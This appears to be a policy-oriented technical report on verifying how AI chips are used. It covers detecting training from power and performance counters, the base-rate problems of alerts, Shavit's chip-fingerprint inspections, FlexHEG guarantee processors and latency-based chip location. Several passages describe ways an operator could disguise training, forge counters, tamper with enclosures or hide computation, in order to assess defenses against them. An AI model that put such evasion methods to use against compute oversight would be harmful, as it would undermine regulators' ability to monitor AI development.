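| Gargiulo and Kulp | Supply current, 10 million readings a second | One H200 | 17 language models, 25 non-AI workloads | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work |
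| Kimpson | Supply current, about 200,000 readings a second | One H200 | One small language model and some non-AI work, 62 runs over 23.4 hours | Caught at least 99.9% of training windows; one false alarm in 8.8 hours |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated facility power, 20 readings a second | None | Simulated training, fine-tuning and inference | Caught at least 96% of undisguised training, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute windows |

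### Unfamiliar but legitimate work

These figures depend on how closely the test resembles the data used to build the detector. When Rahman and Tajdari left one ordinary workload out of the training data and tested on it, average accuracy was 97.6 percent. When they instead left out a whole GPU model, accuracy stayed above 99 percent for every GPU model, which is encouraging for a regulator who wants one classifier for many sites. Gargiulo and Kulp's 97 percent likewise comes from language models absent from the training data, though they used only one GPU and made sure that every five-second training recording contained a complete optimizer update.

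Kimpson then used his own recordings to test two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published, and the results were much worse. One had learned from disguised training as well as ordinary work. It detected all three runs in which training shared the GPU with inference, but it also labeled every window of prefill as training. Every chatbot does prefill, the stage of inference in which the model reads the user's prompt. The other classifier wrongly flagged only 2.4 percent of prefill but missed one of the three hidden runs entirely. The test was hard because Kimpson's equipment and model differed from theirs, but a regulator's classifier would face the same difficulty at every new data center.

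Kimpson's own method avoids having to define training. The operator declares what the GPU will run, the verifier records that work, and a model fitted only to those recordings flags anything that looks different. The method's accuracy therefore depends on the recordings. When Kimpson left prefill out of them, the detector flagged all prefill work. In a rougher check, a detector fitted to recordings from a single day wrongly flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days. Training that runs while the verifier is recording can also make the detector miss later training, with no warning that this has happened.

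The low false-alarm count in the table also rests on little evidence, because almost all of the 8.8 hours was idle time. Kimpson's monitor covered less than half an hour of declared inference on the test day. It raised no alarms in that time, but a true rate of up to about six false alarms an hour would be consistent with that result.

### Operators who disguise training

Rahman and Tajdari ran five rounds in which one side invented ways to disguise a workload and the other retrained the classifier. After retraining on a disguise, the classifier detected it 100 percent of the time. It detected disguises it had not been trained on 95.2 percent of the time on average, excluding those designed with knowledge of its inner workings. It detected the hardest of those 42.6 percent of the time.

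Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises. Their classifier caught at least 99 percent of training hidden by three disguises it had not been trained on, but only 48 to 88 percent of training hidden by the fourth. Adding a rule that looked for the dip during the optimizer update raised that to at least 98 percent. The disguises also reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, the most effective disguise hid training in 73 percent of five-minute windows, but a day of observation still caught 87 percent of such runs. In small real training runs, training with the same disguise took 93 percent more computation to reach the same result.

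The defenders did well in these contests, but the researchers chose both the disguises and the defenses, and a state that wanted to hide training would presumably put more effort into disguising it.

Rahman and Tajdari's results also assume that the operator cannot falsify the counters. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* warns that anyone with enough control over the host computer can reset, forge or suppress them. Rahman and Tajdari accept that a working system would need a protected way to read the counters, signed transmission of the results, and proof that nobody has replaced the monitoring software. An outside probe avoids most of these requirements, but an inspector has to attach it to the hardware and keep the operator away from it.

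*Timing and Memory Telemetry* describes a method for detecting GPU use that is intended to work without trusted hardware. A verifier sends the GPU timed puzzles, and slow answers suggest that the GPU is busy with something else. The method can indicate that a GPU is in use, but not whether it is training a model or rendering a film.

### Traffic between chips and power at the fence

Large training runs use thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so in principle this traffic should make the runs detectable. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6 percent of disguised training on several GPUs, which they attribute partly to its distinctive traffic over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. But none of their nine counters measures NVLink, so their classifier can only have detected the traffic's indirect effects. They also tested no more than eight GPUs in a single machine.

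Measuring the traffic directly is harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says it would be very difficult to add taps to the connections between individual chips. Taps between servers would be easier, because those links carry around 100 gigabytes a second instead of terabytes, but they would reveal less. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that traffic within a server is unlikely to distinguish training from inference, since both divide a model among several chips. It also argues against using the number of chips in a job as a test, because an uncooperative operator could split one large job into several that look harmless.

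Even less information is available from outside the building. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the traffic that distinguishes a training cluster stays on its internal network. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and the paper argues that a load of that size does not show that a facility is doing AI work. Kimpson and colleagues learn more by looking at how the load varies over time. Training alternates between computing at high power and exchanging results at lower power, about once a second, so a meter that takes two readings a second could detect the cycle, although the average load on an electricity bill would not reveal it. Their evidence comes from simulation, and they concede that other periodic loads, such as a regular stream of inference requests, would also trigger the detector.

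### Why an accurate detector can be wrong half the time

Suppose a regulator monitors 100,000 GPUs, and 1 percent of them are running the workload it is looking for. The detector catches 99 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest.

- True alerts: 99% of 1,000 GPUs = 990
- False alerts: 1% of 99,000 GPUs = 990

Half of the alerts are false, although the detector is right about 99 percent of the GPUs. The innocent GPUs outnumber the others so heavily that a small error rate among them produces just as many alerts. In general, if a share *p* of GPUs runs the workload, and the detector catches a share *d* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then

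share of alerts that are true = *pd* ÷ (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, the same 100,000 GPUs would produce 989 true alerts and about 3,030 false ones, so only about one alert in four would be right. Their paper reports that 97.4 percent of the runs the classifier labeled as training were training. That share is higher, despite the same error rates, because more than half of the runs in their experiment were training, whereas the workload in the example is rare. Training is common in AI data centers, but training that breaks a rule should be rare if the rule has any effect.

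An automatic penalty would be hard to justify on these numbers. If each alert throttled the chip, 990 legitimate GPUs would slow down along with the 990 that the regulator wanted to stop. For 99 percent of alerts to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 percent to about 0.01 percent. To be reasonably confident of a rate that low, a tester would need to observe about 30,000 independent cases of legitimate work without a false alarm, far more than the 537 non-training runs that Rahman and Tajdari had.

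Continuous monitoring multiplies the opportunities for error. A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a detector with a 1 percent false-alarm rate per window would produce about three false alarms a day at every facility that was doing nothing wrong. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the windows before raising an alarm. They compare each window's score with the scores of 5,000 simulated windows without a main training run and calculate

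*p* = (1 + number of those windows that score at least as high) ÷ 5,001

*e* = 1 ÷ (2√*p*)

Here *p* measures how ordinary the window is, and *e* is its weight as evidence. The system multiplies the *e* values together and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A typical window has a *p* of 0.5 and an *e* of about 0.7, which lowers the product. A window that scores higher than all 5,000 has an *e* of about 35, so two such windows in a row are enough to raise an alarm. In 2,000 simulated days without a main training run, the system raised three false alarms.

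Repeating a check helps only if it doesn't repeat the same errors. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier mislabeled every window of Kimpson's prefill, and another week of monitoring would only have added more confident mistakes, so a second check has to use different evidence. In the example, an independent check with the same error rates would confirm 980 of the true alerts and only about 10 of the false ones.

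Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to ask questions but does not by itself establish a violation. The operator may have made a mistake or had a good reason to depart from the declared work. In the example, a regulator would have to make 1,980 inquiries, though it could probably close many of them by checking the operator's job records.

A company that runs a mining detector has an easier task. When it gets an unexpected alert, it can usually ask its own staff what the machine is supposed to be doing, and a false alert takes up little more than their time.

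### What the label leaves out

Even a correct alert does not show what the work is for or which customer is running it, because the counters record neither. A hospital training a model to read scans and an army training one to pick targets run the same kinds of calculation. Rahman and Tajdari present it as a privacy advantage that their counters reveal nothing about a customer's data, code or model. An alert also does not show that a model improved. Kimpson tested his detector on a run that discarded every update, and it flagged the entire run.

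The capability of the resulting model is even harder to infer from a chip's measurements. Regulators have often used the total amount of computation in a training run as a rough guide to capability. A US executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. NVIDIA's older A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second in a common format for AI work, so a single A100 would need about 10,000 years to reach that total. An alert from one GPU therefore does not show whether a run is near such a threshold. Someone would have to identify which chips were part of the same run and add up their operations.

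Power readings give only a loose limit on that total. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that the energy used per operation varies widely with the data and the number format. In their worst case, an A100's power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's full capacity in the declared format. Signed training records could give a better count. But models trained with the same amount of computation can still differ greatly in capability, depending on the data and methods used, so someone has to test a model to find out how capable it is.

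## Proposals for chips that keep a record of AI training

To find out how much computation a model took, or what data went into it, a regulator needs a record of the training run, not just a classifier's label, and a way to check that the developer did not fabricate the record. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a system to provide both. Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022 with about 6 × 10²³ operations.

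In this system, AI chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training, developers keep a full record of each run, and governments maintain a registry of who owns which chip. Inspectors pick chips at random from the registry, read the fingerprints, and check them against the developer's record. The chip only records; it neither evaluates whether a run breaks a rule nor stops the run. Shavit's proposal is aimed at a company or government that would break a rule only if it expected to get away with it.

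### A fingerprint from each chip

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has too many weights to fit in one chip's memory, so developers split them into pieces, called shards, and put one on each chip. Shavit's firmware would work like this:

1. At a random moment, about once every ten days in his example, the firmware briefly pauses the chip.
2. It copies the shard to the host computer, and the owner keeps the copy in storage.
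3. It calculates a cryptographic hash of the shard and saves the hash on the chip, in memory that only the firmware can write to. Alternatively, the chip signs the hash and sends it to a server that the inspectors trust.
4. Later, an inspector reads the hash and asks the owner for the shard that produces it. No other data will produce the same hash in practice, so the owner cannot hand over the weights of some harmless model.

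The random timing matters because an owner who knew the schedule could load false weights just before each snapshot.

All this depends on the chip refusing firmware that its manufacturer has not signed, and on the manufacturer signing only versions that save fingerprints. Shavit cites NVIDIA's mining limiter as a similar firmware mechanism, though the limiter's record is mixed. He does ask for rollback protection, and for chips to attest well before an inspection that they have updated their firmware.

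The firmware also has to find the weights, which different programs keep in different parts of memory. Shavit sees no straightforward way for it to distinguish neural network training from climate modeling, so the classification problem arises here too. Until someone solves it, he would let owners exempt some of their chips, and the system would verify only the rest. A developer could then do a forbidden training run on the exempt chips. Shavit hopes regulators would use their leverage to shrink the exempt share over time.

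### Checking the training record

A fingerprint shows only that certain weights were on a certain chip. The developer's record, which Shavit calls a training transcript, has to show how those weights were produced. It contains the settings of the run, the training data in order, and checkpoints, which are copies of all the weights saved at regular intervals. Anyone who repeats the training with the same settings and data should arrive at almost the same weights.

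Repeating a whole run would cost as much as the original. Shavit therefore borrows a shortcut from proof of learning, a method that other researchers devised in 2021 for showing who trained a model. The verifier picks a checkpoint *A* and the next one, *B*, and repeats only the training steps between them. This produces a new set of weights, *B′*. The segment passes if

distance between *B* and *B′* < *ε*

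where *ε* is a small allowance for the slight differences that hardware introduces. The verifier does this for a few segments, including one that leads to the weights on an inspected chip.

Developers would not want to give a regulator their data and weights, so they would first submit only hashes of the transcript. The actual files would go into a "trusted cluster", a set of isolated computers that both sides have agreed on. The cluster confirms that the files match the hashes, reruns the chosen segments of training and outputs a pass or a fail. It can also check whether the run complies with the rule's limits on, for example, total computation, the kind of training data, or the finished model's score on a test of dangerous abilities.

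The least finished part is the defense against forged transcripts. Researchers have already published ways to fool the original proof of learning, and Shavit's version faces a harder opponent. The forger here knows the true record and may be willing to spend more computation on the forgery than on the run itself. He leaves a provably secure method to future research and offers partial defenses:

- Every run has to start from random weights that a short, known seed generates. This stops a developer from passing off one long run as several short ones.
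- The chip stores a hash of the planned data and settings at the start, before anyone can know which weights the snapshots will catch.
- Verifiers keep some of their tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does with its methods for detecting nuclear activity.

Shavit notes that advance commitment does not obviously work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because the data does not exist when the run begins. This gap is more serious now than in 2023 because developers of leading models use reinforcement learning heavily.

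### A registry of every chip

Random inspection works only if the list of chips is complete. Shavit thinks governments could compile a complete list because so few factories make advanced chips. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants could produce features of 14 nanometers or smaller. An international body would count the chips as they left the factory, follow them through packaging, and enter each chip's identity and owner in a directory. Owners would report every resale and loss.

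BIS has nothing like this today. Shavit acknowledges that companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, many without the necessary security features, and that governments may be unable to find some of them. The system would miss a training run done entirely on untracked chips, and such a run could be large. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China. At the speed Shavit assumes for an H100, these could together perform 10²⁶ operations in about two days, although they presumably belong to many owners and are not all in one network.

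For an inspection, either an inspector visits the data center or the owner removes the server's storage drives and ships it to a neutral site. The inspector reads the chip's serial number both electronically and on its surface, so transferring a sticker, as alleged in the Super Micro case, would not be enough to fool the inspector. The inspector then copies the hashes and looks for signs of tampering.

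### How many chips to inspect

Suppose that a share *q* of an owner's chips hold evidence of an undeclared run, and inspectors test *n* chips at random. The chance that they find at least one with evidence is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If 1 percent of the chips hold evidence of a training run and inspectors test 300 at random, the chance of detecting the run is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. Each chip has a 99 percent chance of being clean, but the run goes undetected only if all 300 are clean.

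The total number of chips does not appear in the formula. A sample of 300 works as well for an owner with five million chips as for one with 50,000, provided that 1 percent of the chips hold evidence in both cases. But a run of a given size uses a smaller share of a larger stock. A run on 1,000 chips uses 1 percent of a stock of 100,000 but 0.1 percent of a stock of a million. Inspecting 300 chips from the larger stock would detect the run 26 percent of the time, and a 95 percent chance of detection would require inspecting about 3,000.

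Some chips in the run will also hold no fingerprint, because the snapshots are infrequent and random. At an average of one every ten days, a chip that trains for 30 days has a 1 − e⁻³, or 95 percent, chance of holding at least one. When the run and the inspection period are equally long, Shavit's formula for the share of chips with evidence amounts to

*q* = *H* ÷ (*a* × *T* × *C*) × (1 − e^(−*fT*))

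Here *H* is the number of operations in the run, *a* is the number of operations a single chip can perform in a day, *T* is the length of the run in days, *C* is the total number of chips, and *f* is the number of snapshots per chip per day.

Shavit applies this to a run of about 10²⁵ operations somewhere in a world stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. About 0.012 percent of the chips would hold evidence of the run. To have a 90 percent chance of catching it within 30 days of its end, inspectors would need to test about 232,000 chips a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector per year, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. By the same formula, a run of 10²⁶ operations would need only about 23 inspectors. But Shavit assumes the rate of 1,000 chips a year, which allows a couple of hours per chip, and a careful search for tampering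 might take longer.

His guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the legal limit, because a fingerprint from the first half of such a run would look the same if the developer had stopped before exceeding the limit. Inspectors can compensate by setting their own threshold at half the limit.

Missing chips are a bigger problem than the formula suggests. A sample of 300 contains, on average, only three chips with evidence. An owner who could report those three as broken or lost would pass the inspection. Shavit proposes investigating when an owner loses many chips, but a regulator would have to treat even a few chips missing from the sample as suspicious until the owner accounted for them.

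### When the evidence is in one building

The chips in a large training run are usually close together, so the evidence may all be in one data center. This doesn't affect the chance of finding it if inspectors sample from the whole registry with every chip equally likely to be selected, but it greatly reduces that chance if they save on travel by testing many chips at a few sites.

Take an owner with 100 data centers of 1,000 chips each, where every chip in one of the buildings holds evidence. That is again 1 percent of all the chips, and each of the following plans uses 300 inspections:

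| Plan | Chance of finding the run |
| --- | --- |
| 300 chips at random from the whole registry | 95% |
| 100 chips at each of three randomly chosen data centers | 3% |
| Three chips at every data center | 100% |

The second plan fails because the chips in a building are so alike that once an inspector has tested one, testing the other 99 adds no information. Spreading the inspections across buildings solves this but requires visiting nearly all of them, since even the random draw would on average include chips from 95 of the 100 buildings. Shipping the selected servers to a neutral site would avoid most of the travel.

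Concentration also makes access more important. If a government bars inspectors from one building because it is used for military work, they have no chance of finding evidence there, however many chips they test elsewhere.

Owners could also spread a run across several companies, so that an audit of any one company would find only a small share of its chips involved. Shavit proposes treating all owners as one and sampling their combined stock of chips. He concedes that this takes many more inspections and is probably feasible only for the largest runs.

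### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

In Shavit's proposal, people check a training run after it ends. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would move much of that checking to a small processor next to the AI chip. The concept comes from the researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple, and ARIA, a British government research funder, commissioned a three-part report on it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) explains the purpose, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers the engineering. James Petrie, the lead author of both, also designed the offline licensing scheme.

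The small processor, called the guarantee processor, monitors the data and instructions that go into and out of the AI chip. Ideally all of them pass through it, so that it does not rely on anything the AI chip reports about itself. Petrie and Aarne think the most promising place for it is the network card, which carries data between servers. They want the guarantee processor's design to be public, so that a suspicious government could take chips at random and compare them with the published plans.

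A sealed enclosure protects both chips. To verify past use, the enclosure only has to show inspectors if someone has opened it. To guarantee future use, it also has to respond to being opened. Sensors, such as a fine conductive mesh in the walls, would detect the breach and cause the secret keys to be deleted, after which the chip could no longer sign anything. The response could also destroy the AI chip, for instance by blowing microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues would keep this trigger separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could set it off remotely.

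The third element is a set of rules that authorized parties can update. The processor accepts a new version only if at least *k* of *n* named parties have signed it. With five governments and *k* = 4, for example, no government could change the rules alone, and any two could block a change.

An owner might not install an update. If the device is used only for verification, this does little harm, because each signed statement includes the version of the rules the device follows, and the verifier can reject statements made under an old version. If the device is meant to enforce the rules, Petrie and Aarne would make the chip require a license, renewed perhaps every three months, that specifies the oldest version allowed. FlexHEG then becomes a form of offline licensing, which gives whoever issues the licenses power over owners.

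### Adding up a run across many chips

Petrie and Aarne propose a way to total the operations in a training run that many chips share. Each guarantee processor would keep a log with a separate entry for every chip whose work has contributed to the data it holds. Whenever a chip sends data to another, it would send the log too. The receiving processor would add any new entries to its own log and, where both logs have an entry for the same chip, keep the higher number.

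The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add this to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, A's log lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000.

Such a log takes up about 30 megabytes for a million chips, which is little compared with the gigabytes the chips normally exchange. But Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that a full list of every task performed by a million chips would grow by 10 gigabytes every second, faster than a solid-state drive can write. The processors would therefore have to summarize the tasks as they went along.

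A developer could still hide computation by feeding the results of one run into the next as ordinary training data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor confirm that outside data was produced by humans, or that the system delay its use. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a delay of three months, they calculate that a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ operations by chaining runs. The same rule would hinder honest developers who train on text written by other models, since no auditor could certify it as human.

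### Disclosing the work or proving a claim about it

These designs differ in how much a developer has to reveal:

| Design | What the owner hands over | What the verifier learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logs for an auditor | Memory snapshots, code and input data | Nearly everything about the run |
| Shavit's transcripts | Hashes, with the real files going only into the trusted cluster | Whether the record is genuine and the run followed the rules |
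| FlexHEG certificate | A signed statement, such as "this model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations" | Whether that statement is true |

Petrie and Aarne also describe compromises for the first design. The owner could keep the logs and open them only after an incident, as airlines do with flight recorders, or release them after a delay, when they are less useful to competitors.

A FlexHEG certificate can reveal so little because the guarantee processor has direct access to the work. In the version that Petrie and Aarne favor, the developer's software declares each operation as the chip performs it, such as multiplying two blocks of numbers. The processor recalculates a random portion of the results to confirm the declarations, checks all the declared operations against the rule, and signs only the conclusion. Petrie and Aarne suggest making the processor about as powerful as one of the 192 computing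 units in NVIDIA's Blackwell chip, so it could repeat roughly half a percent of the work.

A zero-knowledge proof is another way to prove a claim without revealing the facts behind it, and it relies on mathematics. Shavit judged these proofs too slow for training large models. A FlexHEG certificate relies instead on the device keeping its signing key secret. Anyone who extracted the key could sign a false certificate that looked valid, and because the certificate contains no details, a verifier would have nothing else to check.

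A developer needs more evidence to prove that it has not trained a model above a threshold, because it has to account for everything its chips have done. The certified workloads and certified idle time must add up to the chips' full capacity, which is possible only if all the developer's chips have the device.

A certificate also requires a rule precise enough for a program to apply, such as "fewer than 10²⁶ operations" rather than "the model is safe." When the device cannot determine whether the rule was met, Petrie and colleagues suggest that the verifier's representative study the records in a controlled room without removing anything.

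Dalrymple's original vision was even more private. The devices would enforce the rules by themselves and send no reports, and no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, now consider this infeasible for at least the first versions. Some information has to reach the authorities because a device cannot check every rule. Early FlexHEG devices, too, would need occasional physical inspections and a registry of owners and locations for the inspectors to use.

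### What existing chips could run

Some of this could start on chips already in use, though usually in a weaker form:

| Part | On existing chips? | Main limitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signed records from software, using confidential computing | Yes, on recent chips | The owner can run other work without the software |
| Fingerprints or counters in firmware | Possibly, if the manufacturer writes and signs the firmware | Outsiders would find the firmware hard to audit |
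| Guarantee processor in the network card | Possibly, as a replacement part | Data-center operators must agree to replace the cards |
| Seals and cameras | Yes | They reveal tampering but do not stop it |
| Guarantee processor on the AI chip | No | It needs a new chip design |

Signed software records were the furthest along when Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025. Two companies, EQTY Lab and Mithril Security, were developing ways to use confidential computing to record how a developer trained a model. At the time, NVIDIA offered confidential computing only within a single server, while large training runs need thousands of servers.

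Prototypes of other pieces also existed. Petrie and colleagues cite one from the nonprofit OpenMined that tests a model without showing the model to the tester or the test to the developer. Petrie and Aarne mention a FlexHEG prototype that measures power in detail. Neither combines a guarantee processor with a sealed enclosure.

Petrie and Aarne propose a program for a complete version, costing $10 million to $100 million. They estimate that its four projects (the enclosure, the processor, the record of operations and the automatic checks) would take roughly 40 to 90 person-years in total, not counting the work of combining the parts. They think deployment could take two to four years if the result is easy to add to current hardware.

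Building FlexHEG into the AI chips themselves would take longer, an estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years. Manufacturers would need one to four years to change their designs, and the new chips would need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in leading AI development. The stated goal was deployment by 2027, in time for a wave of data-center construction. Even the faster route could have met that goal only if everything had gone well from the start.

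The effect on performance depends largely on encryption, which protects data as it moves between sealed units. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on an H100's direct links to other GPUs would take computing power equal to about 3 percent of the chip's capacity, and that encrypting all traffic between the chip and its memory would take about 11 percent. These are back-of-the-envelope calculations, and dedicated circuits might reduce both figures.

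As a rough guess, they expect developers to accept a cost increase of 1 to 2 percent in typical cases, 5 percent if regulations require it, and 20 percent if there is support at the highest level. Shavit gives no estimate for his own system, but he warns that demanding verification measures can make countries less likely to comply.

### Doubts about tampering and access

Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's attestation and its firmware checks. But he argues that most such attacks damage the chip in ways an inspector would notice, and that inspectors need to find only one tampered chip among the many used in a large training run.

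That reply depends on how well inspectors can spot damage. O'Gara and colleagues point out that as chips grow more complex, they become harder to attack, but an attacker's changes also become harder to find. The microscopes and ion beams that attackers use are getting cheaper. O'Gara and colleagues also describe how an attacker could get around a limit on how many chips may work together by compromising only a few devices and using them to link several permitted groups into one large cluster.

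FlexHEG's enclosure is meant to make tampering harder, but Petrie and Aarne concede that a state could probably break into the best enclosures available today. They found four devices on sale with the highest US government rating for physical protection. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although someone had broken an older model from one of the makers, IBM. These devices protect cryptographic processors, whereas an enclosure for a current AI chip must also let out up to 1,200 watts of heat. But Petrie and Aarne argue that a state would have to break into a large share of a data center's chips without leaving traces, and they admit that nobody knows what this would cost per chip.

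An enclosure that destroys its contents is also a risk to an honest owner. If each enclosure gave a false alarm only once in a thousand years, a cluster of 100,000 would still lose 100 chips a year. Ordinary repairs are also difficult, because opening the enclosure looks like an attack. Petrie and Aarne suggest sealing spare chips inside so the unit keeps working when a few fail.

Inspectors need the owners' permission to enter. A company may worry about its trade secrets, and a government may suspect that the inspectors are spies. Shavit's neutral sites and trusted clusters address some of these concerns. He would treat a refusal as a sign of guilt, as financial auditors do. He also notes that Russia allowed random American inspections of its missiles under the START treaties in exchange for certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits.

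Shavit's answer is convincing for domestic companies, because a regulator can punish one that refuses. Between rival states, it works only as long as both want the agreement to last. Shavit calls his framework non-coercive because it needs the continuing consent of those it monitors. FlexHEG devices that enforce rules would depend less on consent, because they would keep applying the rules after a government changed its mind. But a country with its own chip factories could still make new chips without the device, and Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that states might see enforced rules as a violation of their sovereignty. They suspect that an agreement that covered only verification, with no enforcement in the chip, might be more stable.

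## Locating a chip by the delay of its replies

Finding out roughly where a chip is requires much less than recording a training run, which takes firmware or hardware that can follow what the chip is doing. The chip only has to sign a random number, which recent AI chips can already do, while another computer times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a fast enough reply shows that the chip is close to the computer that timed it.

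Most later work on the idea builds on *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Finding a chip that could be anywhere in the world is difficult, and Brass and Aarne leave several of the problems unsolved. It is easier to confirm that a chip is not in a restricted country, and they think chip makers should probably add this ability as soon as possible.

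Showing that a chip is not at its declared destination is easier than finding it, and smugglers often declare a false destination. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that on October 1, 2026, US authorities arrested a man whom they accuse of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore. Officials who could time the chips' replies would have reason to investigate if the chips never replied quickly to a server near their declared destination, even without knowing where the chips were.

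### From a reply time to a distance

The method needs landmark servers, which are trusted servers at known places. A check runs like this:

1. The landmark sends the chip a fresh random number and notes the time.
2. The chip signs the number with its device key. Its host computer relays the messages.
3. The landmark notes when the reply arrives and checks the signature. Both times come from the landmark's clock, so nobody has to trust the chip's.
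4. The landmark repeats the exchange and keeps the shortest time. Congestion can lengthen a journey but never shorten it, so the shortest time gives the tightest limit.
5. The landmark converts that time into a maximum distance. Other landmarks can do the same, and the chip must be somewhere inside all of the resulting circles.

An unsigned outline that builds on Brass and Aarne's paper and shares its title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests about 20 repetitions. The conversion in the last step is

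distance ≤ speed × (round-trip time − known processing time) ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because the signal travels there and back. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond (ms) in optical fiber and 300 km in a vacuum. The processing time is the time the chip takes to sign. Brass and Aarne use a simpler formula that starts from the one-way travel time and omits processing. If a verifier ignores processing, each millisecond of signing adds 100 km to the circle's radius at fiber speed. The larger circle is less precise but still contains the chip. Subtracting too much is worse because it makes the chip appear closer than it is. A careful verifier would therefore subtract only the shortest time in which the chip could sign.

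Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a reply that took 4 ms, not counting processing. Signals travel through fiber at about 200 km per ms, so the chip is at most 4 × 200 ÷ 2 = 400 km away, or 600 km if the signal traveled at its speed in a vacuum. Guangzhou, in southern China, is roughly 2,600 km from Singapore. A round trip would take at least 26 ms through fiber and more than 17 ms even in a vacuum, so the chip cannot be in Guangzhou. It could still be outside Singapore, for example in Kuala Lumpur, which is about 300 km away.

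| Reply time, less processing | Maximum distance in fiber | Maximum distance in a vacuum | Does it exclude Guangzhou? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 ms | 400 km | 600 km | Yes |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Only if the signal went through fiber |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | No |

The middle row shows why the choice of speed matters. Some radio and laser links are faster than fiber, so an owner with enough money might reply faster than the fiber limit allows. No link can exceed the vacuum limit, but using it clears fewer honest owners. After some experiments with real reply times, Brass and Aarne expect it would often fail to clear chips that are near the landmark, perhaps more than half the time.

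The paper's example of a chip in Tokyo and a landmark in Osaka shows the problem. The measured one-way time is 4.665 ms. If the signal travels at the speed of light in fiber, the chip is within 933 km of Osaka, which rules out China. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit grows to about 1,400 km, which would no longer exclude Shanghai, about 1,360 km from Osaka. The verifier would then need a landmark closer to Tokyo.

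### Why a slow reply proves nothing

A 30 ms reply to the Singapore landmark could have come from Guangzhou, or from the building next door over an indirect route. A slow reply therefore gives the verifier no evidence about whether someone smuggled the chip.

Internet traffic often takes detours because it follows agreements between network companies rather than the shortest path. Brass and Aarne describe a message from Moscow to New York that could pass through Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, covering 11,050 km instead of 7,500 km. In the data they use, the average round trip from Seoul to Shanghai takes about 356 ms, slightly longer than the one from Seoul to Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. By the formula, 356 ms allows a distance of up to 35,600 km, which is farther than any two places on Earth are from each other.

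In the second half of Brass and Aarne's example, a Japanese company resells its chip to a restricted buyer in Shanghai. The one-way time to Osaka rises to 24.24 ms, which raises the chip's maximum distance from Osaka to 4,848 km. A circle of that radius contains all of Japan and much of China. Brass and Aarne conclude only that the chip might be in China and that officials should investigate, but an official who saw the word "failed" beside the chip's number might easily conclude that the chip is in China.

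Repeating the test helps if the cause of a suspicious reading was temporary, but not if the data center's connection always takes an indirect route. The unsigned outline proposes comparing measurements over hours or days and flagging a chip only when the suspicious readings persist. The next steps would be to check the route the messages take and consult the internet provider before anyone opens a formal investigation.

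A change in a chip's reply time can be more revealing than the time itself. If a chip has replied in 4 ms for a year and then starts to take 30 ms, somebody may have moved it. The data center may instead have changed its internet provider, so the change justifies an inquiry but doesn't prove that the chip was moved.

Brass and Aarne also discuss going beyond reporting to "region locking", in which a chip shuts down or limits itself when it cannot verify its location. If the vacuum limit fails to clear chips as often as they suspect, a region lock that used it would disable many legitimate chips. The unsigned outline would allow automatic throttling only after thorough tests of the system's accuracy and security.

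### Estimating a position more closely

Researchers can narrow the circle by timing messages between landmarks a known distance apart, which shows how far a message usually travels in a given time. In the version that the outline recommends, the verifier draws a curve above about 95 percent of the observed distances and treats it as the maximum, even though about one observation in twenty exceeds it. A circle calibrated this way can therefore exclude a computer's true position, which a circle based on the speed of light in a vacuum never does.

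The results are accurate enough to tell most countries apart. A 2022 study in Europe, cited in the outline, reached an accuracy of about 100 km with 80 landmarks. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), by Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, reports locating computers to within 100 km across much of the area it tested; according to the outline, there were 450 landmarks for the United States. These tests located ordinary internet computers, not AI chips signing replies from inside a data center. Accuracy in the permitted countries still needs testing, according to the outline.

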